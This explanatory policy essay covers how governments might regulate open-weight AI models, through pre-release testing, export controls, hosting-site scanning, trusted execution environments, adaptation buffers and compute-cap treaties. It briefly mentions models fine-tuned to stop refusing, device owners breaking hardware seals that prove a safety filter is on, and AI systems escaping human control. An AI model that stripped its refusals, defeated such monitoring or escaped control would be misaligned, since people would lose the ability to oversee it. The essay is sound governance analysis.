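A government can require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, and block publication if the model fails. A Senate draft would give the US government this power and, according to Stan, would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory tests by independent evaluators. They want the government to set the standards because they don't trust AI companies to write their own.

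Testing delays releases, and small developers would probably find it harder to pay for than large ones. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worry more about how far government powers would have to extend. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that a government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models, restrict open ones and even limit access to hosted ones. Its powers would have to grow as models improved, so they ask supporters of these controls to say in advance where they would stop. They are less concerned about voluntary tests, which could give defenders extra time to prepare.

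An American licensing scheme might also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

An article in Just Security, an online law journal, recommends judging the risk of each model and choosing a form of release to suit it. A risky model might go only to vetted users, for instance, while a harmless one goes to everyone. This is more flexible than a ban, but it depends on good tests. Evaluators would have to test the version an attacker would make by training the model not to refuse requests.

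Developers can also delay publishing a new model's weights, offering it only through their own servers for some months so that defenders can see what it can do. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, supports limited delays of this kind in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks it is valuable that openly available models already arrive months or years after closed ones. A developer that waits loses customers, and waiting works only if rivals wait too. If one company holds its weights back for six months and a competitor publishes an equally good model after one month, defenders gain only that month.

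#### Export controls on weights

A government can also allow a model to be used within the country but block its export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of some closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

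The United States first applied export controls to an AI model, and not just to chips, in its June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to an article in Lawfare. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the government had a legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export.

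The day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that developers lose control once they publish weights and that export controls work only when applied at the right chokepoints. For private models, the obvious chokepoint is before the weights are published.

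China is drafting its own controls, which matter more for private AI because the leading open models are Chinese. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a proposal from October that covers 23 AI technologies. It would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access to them through websites and apps. The American directive did almost the opposite, cutting off a hosted service while Chinese companies kept publishing weights.

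The Chinese draft exempts technology made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it would not affect models people have already downloaded. Future open releases would need a licence if they contain restricted technology, though the commerce ministry promises a simplified procedure. The outright bans are narrower, covering the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

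Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly. So far, the rules look more like a condition on open release than a ban. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

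Export controls on open models would end open access for everyone, because a distributor that must keep a model from certain foreigners has to check every customer. According to the Just Security article, such controls would probably also be porous, and they could disrupt innovation and American influence. A country that restricts only its own developers may send users to another country's models. According to a later Just Security article, export controls can still gain time, but they are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when so many people share and adapt open models.

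### Where people download models

Many people get open models from a few websites, especially Hugging Face. These sites could refuse to host dangerous models, scan uploads for models altered to stop refusing requests, or ask downloaders for identification. They already remove some models voluntarily. These measures would burden researchers and hobbyists who publish altered models for good reasons, and people who want to download models anonymously.

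Copying is the main problem in governing private models. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Such a network has no single operator who could be ordered to remove a file.

App stores have more control over what runs on phones, since most iPhone owners can install apps only through Apple. But some chat apps let the user load any compatible file of weights, so Apple would have to check the files as well as the app. Laptop owners can usually install whatever they like.

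Distribution controls may still prevent harm that depends on convenience. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may not bother if the program isn't in the app store or on the first page of search results, although a fraud gang will find a copy of the model it wants.

### On the device

Some chips contain a sealed area whose contents even the machine's operator can't read, called a *trusted execution environment*. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how this area can prove to an outsider which software it runs. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to prevent catastrophes from very advanced AI. The proof takes four steps:

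1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip.
2. As the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key that traces back to the secret one.
4. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

If the approved software passes every question through a safety filter, the outsider knows the filter was on without reading any conversation. Gloria Z offers this as an answer to people who think society has to give up privacy to prevent misuse. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already use such sealed areas in cloud AI services to show customers that the company can't read their data. A purely mathematical proof can also show that a certain model produced an answer, but it slows the model down by several orders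 of magnitude.

The proof shows only which software is running, so someone still has to check that the software does what it should. Outsiders also have to trust the chip. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem, because it is hard to verify that the hardware works as its manufacturer claims.

#### A data centre and a billion phones

A data-centre company has a reason to provide the proof because its customers ask for it and will pay for privacy. Inspectors have a limited number of buildings to visit, and guards can stop people from opening the machines.

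On a private device, the seal has to withstand tampering by the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as they like. If one owner in 100,000 broke the seal, a billion phones would include 10,000 unguarded ones.

The outsider also needs something to withhold when the proof fails. A company with a closed model can refuse to unlock the weights until a phone proves that it is running the official app. But someone who has downloaded an open model already has the weights and can run them on any chip that doesn't require proof. To prevent this, governments would have to make manufacturers block unapproved software on consumer chips, which would affect everyone who writes their own programs, most of whom have nothing to do with AI.

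A milder rule could require chips to detect and limit certain kinds of AI work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed putting such features in chips' built-in software. Toner doubts that these features would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

Building limits into consumer hardware has a discouraging precedent. In 2021 Nvidia built a limit on cryptocurrency mining into a gaming card, the RTX 3060, to keep miners from buying up the supply. It then accidentally disabled the limit with a test version of its driver. New chips also take years to replace old ones, and older cards without a limit would keep working.

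*Safe runtime environments* place fewer demands on the hardware. They are software that encloses a model and limits what it can access. Sokhansanj's proposals for local AI include configurable ones, so an owner could, for example, let an agent read one folder but not send emails. Such limits take little effort and could prevent many accidents, but they don't stop an owner who wants to cause harm, because that person can turn them off.

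### Preparing for the harm

Governments can also make the harm harder to cause. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that society adapt to advanced AI as well as control which models spread. It argues that such control becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner's version of this idea distinguishes two goals a government might have: keeping track of the best models at any given time, which need enormous clusters of chips, and keeping one fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, out of the wrong hands. The second goal gets steadily harder because the ability becomes cheaper every year. Toner calls the time before it spreads an *adaptation buffer*, in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

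To defend against cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building defensive tools with the best models available, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and funding vaccines that work against many germs. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as examples.

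Such measures have worked before. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free programs have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted these programs and had better access than attackers to the systems they were testing. But in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition this time either, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids.

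The length of the buffer depends on the lag between the best models and the models an attacker can run privately. Suppose an ability reaches open models on powerful servers six months after it first appears, and gaming cards after twelve. Defenders then have this long:

| When defenders start | Before attackers can use a private server | Before attackers can use a gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before the ability first appears, thanks to a forecast | 12 months | 18 months |
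| When it first appears | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three months later | 3 months | 9 months |

Toner proposes lengthening the buffer in two ways, by forecasting threats and by delaying releases. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old software, for example, would be ready for an attacker with a server only if someone had forecast the threat. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

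The buffer can also end without warning. Toner notes that someone may discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also doesn't claim that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at providing. They reject strict controls partly because controls would gain only a few months, but defenders would have only those same few months to prepare. The short lag is a problem for both strategies, and it makes work that can start before the ability appears, such as DNA screening, especially valuable.

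### Treaties that cap computing clusters

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want a treaty that bans owning a large cluster of AI chips without international monitoring. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. A draft agreement from MIRI's technical governance team sets the limit at the equivalent of sixteen H100s.

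Such caps mainly limit training. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak speed perform about 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. Nobody could train a frontier model today with eight H100s. But the same eight cards have 640 gigabytes of memory, and GLM-5.3 fits on five of them at 4 bits per weight, so the cap would allow someone to run one of the best open models without monitoring.

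The cap on training would weaken too. If the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, as Ansari estimates, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²³ in a little over four years. The eight permitted cards could train it in a year. To stay effective, the treaty would have to keep lowering its limit until it covered gaming computers.

Toner illustrates where this leads by imagining that a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

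A treaty could slow this process by restricting the research that makes AI more efficient, and MIRI's draft includes limits on research into AI algorithms and hardware. These limits would be far harder to enforce than limits on chips, since a better algorithm can begin as an idea in someone's head. They would also restrict scientific freedom much more.

A treaty also needs the United States and China, which have so far agreed on much less. They have promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, according to AsiaOne. In Brookings' *AI Risks from Non-State Actors*, American and Chinese experts explore whether the two countries could cooperate against misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups. Both governments have reason to fear such groups, so this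 cooperation is a more promising place to start than a cap on their own computing clusters.

### The case for leaving models private

Confidentiality is the most familiar reason to run a model at home, and it matters well beyond medicine and law. People tell chatbots about their marriages, debts and unfinished ideas. If a provider stores these conversations, they can be stolen, or a court can order the provider to hand them over. The owner of a local model decides which conversations to keep. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted evidence, though the users had no part in the dispute.

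Sealed areas in cloud chips could give users much of the confidentiality of a model on their own device, along with access to better models. But users would still have to trust the chipmaker and the software, and the company running the service could still refuse to serve them.

Government surveillance is a more serious concern. Sokhansanj points out that outsiders can monitor a local model only by hacking into the machine. If a responsible company introduces monitoring to catch terrorists, a government could later use it to find its critics. An activist in a country with secret police can't assume that the people reading the logs have good intentions.

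Providers also decide what users may ask. Sokhansanj argues that their restrictions are often too broad and block legitimate requests about education, political organising and other sensitive subjects. Some providers must comply with national censorship. A user who is refused can try another provider, but if every provider follows the same rules, only a local model can avoid them.

A local model also can't be taken away. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for almost three weeks in June because of a dispute between the company and the government. Providers can raise prices, change their terms or close a service. A clinic or small business that has built its work around a model may reasonably want a copy that keeps working, even if it isn't the best available.

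The most ambitious argument for leaving models private is about power. If a few companies own all the capable AI, they can decide who uses it and on what terms. Sokhansanj notes that even critics of the big technology platforms have to use those platforms to organise against them. AI could deepen this dependence, since people use it to think and write as well as to communicate. Oversight by providers doesn't solve the problem because it covers their customers, not the providers themselves. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

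Past attempts to control software are a warning. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption could hide criminals' messages, so it restricted exports, proposed a way for officials to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a 1995 bill that, as first written, would have criminalized publishing bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

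That second case seems the better model for AI, since it punishes people who intend harm and leaves everyone else alone. But the comparison with encryption is limited, because a sufficiently capable model might help design a weapon, while encryption can only hide the plan to make one. If a single misuse could kill thousands of people, punishing the culprit afterwards isn't enough.

These arguments don't all depend on equally powerful models. A therapist can summarise notes, or an activist draft a leaflet, with a model that fits on a laptop today. Testing only the most capable models before release would leave nearly all such uses unaffected. But open models can check the power of large companies only if they can compete with those companies' models, and models that capable worry governments most. Universities, cooperatives and small companies could run them on their own servers, which would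 spread power while leaving more people in a position to notice misuse than if individuals ran them on their phones.

### Whose business the warnings serve

Defenders of open models often add that the companies warning about them have a commercial interest in doing so. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their advantage in the market. A rule that slowed open releases would protect the labs' prices.

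Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) makes the charge more bluntly, against Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that leading labs must improve their models more slowly, and Musk and Altman soon voiced support. *Global Times* claims that their real motive is to keep their hold on the market, and cites as evidence that their companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. *Global Times* belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own interest in the success of Chinese models.

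The conflict of interest is real, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are false. Groups with no AI to sell are also concerned about catastrophic risk. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen all signed the September letter to the Senate, which calls for rules that bind the large labs but must not be written by them. The letter is about advanced AI in general, though, so it doesn't specifically support restricting open models.

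The labs also haven't all asked for such restrictions. Rostoum, in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, describes Anthropic as steering Washington away from a hasty ban. Some opponents of restrictions also have a financial interest. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports that more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged policymakers in July to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models as well as to the big labs.

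Evidence from people without a stake in the outcome is therefore worth more than either side's statements. Government testers at AISI and CAISI have found that open models are becoming good at hacking, which supports part of what the labs say but doesn't justify every rule they might favour. Even a sincere warning can lead to a licensing scheme that only the largest companies can afford. To avoid this, a government could pay for the tests itself.
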